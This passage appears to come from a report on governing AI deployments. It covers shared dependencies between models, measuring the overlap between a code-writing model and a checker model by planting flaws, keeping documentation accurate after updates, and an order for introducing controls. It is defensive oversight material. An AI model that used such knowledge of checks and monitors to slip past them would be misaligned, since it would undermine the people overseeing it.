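Disclosure by suppliers can help an organisation choose models that fail in different ways. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, calls for the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem objects that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model. The table lists some of the dependencies he suggests looking for.

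| What two models may share | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Suppliers disclose their sources, or testers plant marked examples in public data |
| Base model | Measure how often the two fail together |
| Instructions and tools | Compare their configurations |
| A mistaken requirement | The person responsible for the requirement reviews it |

Suppliers don't always disclose shared dependencies, so an organisation may have to measure joint failures itself. Ghanem shows how planted flaws can help with this when one model writes code and another checks it. If the checker misses 30% of the writer's own flaws but only 10% of similar flaws that someone else planted, its failures overlap with the writer's. This test only partly substitutes for disclosure, which can warn of a shared dependency before any failure occurs.

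### Documents that an update makes wrong

Updating can also undermine transparency, because a document describes the version tested before it was written. Suppose the hospital in Bansal and colleagues' example had written a guide advising doctors to rely on the AI for elderly patients. The update would make the guide's accuracy figure of 95% too low, which does little harm, but it would also make the advice about elderly patients dangerous.

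The most useful warnings are specific, which makes them especially likely to go out of date when a model is updated. "AI can make mistakes" stays true after every update but gives users little help. "Check its answers about blue squares" helps a great deal until an update changes where the model makes errors, and then it directs users' attention to the wrong place. Figures for combinations of models can also go out of date while each model's own figures stay correct. In the two-model example, a statement that agreed answers are wrong 1.3% of the time would be off by a factor of two after the update.

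There seems to be little research on how often documentation for AI systems goes out of date, or how much harm this does. A sensible precaution is to attach a version and a test date to every factual claim, and to rerun the test behind it before each release. If the developer doesn't have time to rerun a test, they can mark the claim as untested for the new version. This option matters most for security updates, which shouldn't wait for new documentation.

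### An order for introducing the controls

No study seems to have compared different orders for introducing these controls, so the order below is inferred from the evidence on how the controls interact.

1. Start with a change log, version records and a set of test cases with known answers. They are fairly cheap, and without them an organisation can't tell whether the other controls work.
2. Set up a process for testing, installing and reversing updates. Urgent security patches come first, even if the records are incomplete.
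3. Give one person authority over the safety of the whole system, then add reviewers and measure what they catch with planted errors.
4. Add a second model if tests show that the two fail on different cases. It comes after the reviewers because, when two equally accurate models disagree, someone has to settle the disagreement.
5. Publish performance figures and specific warnings once there is a routine for testing them again after each update.

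Some systems need a different order. A backup provider for outages can come at the start because it doesn't depend on a reviewer. Systems that act too fast for people to intervene, or whose actions nobody can reverse, need fixed limits before they go live.
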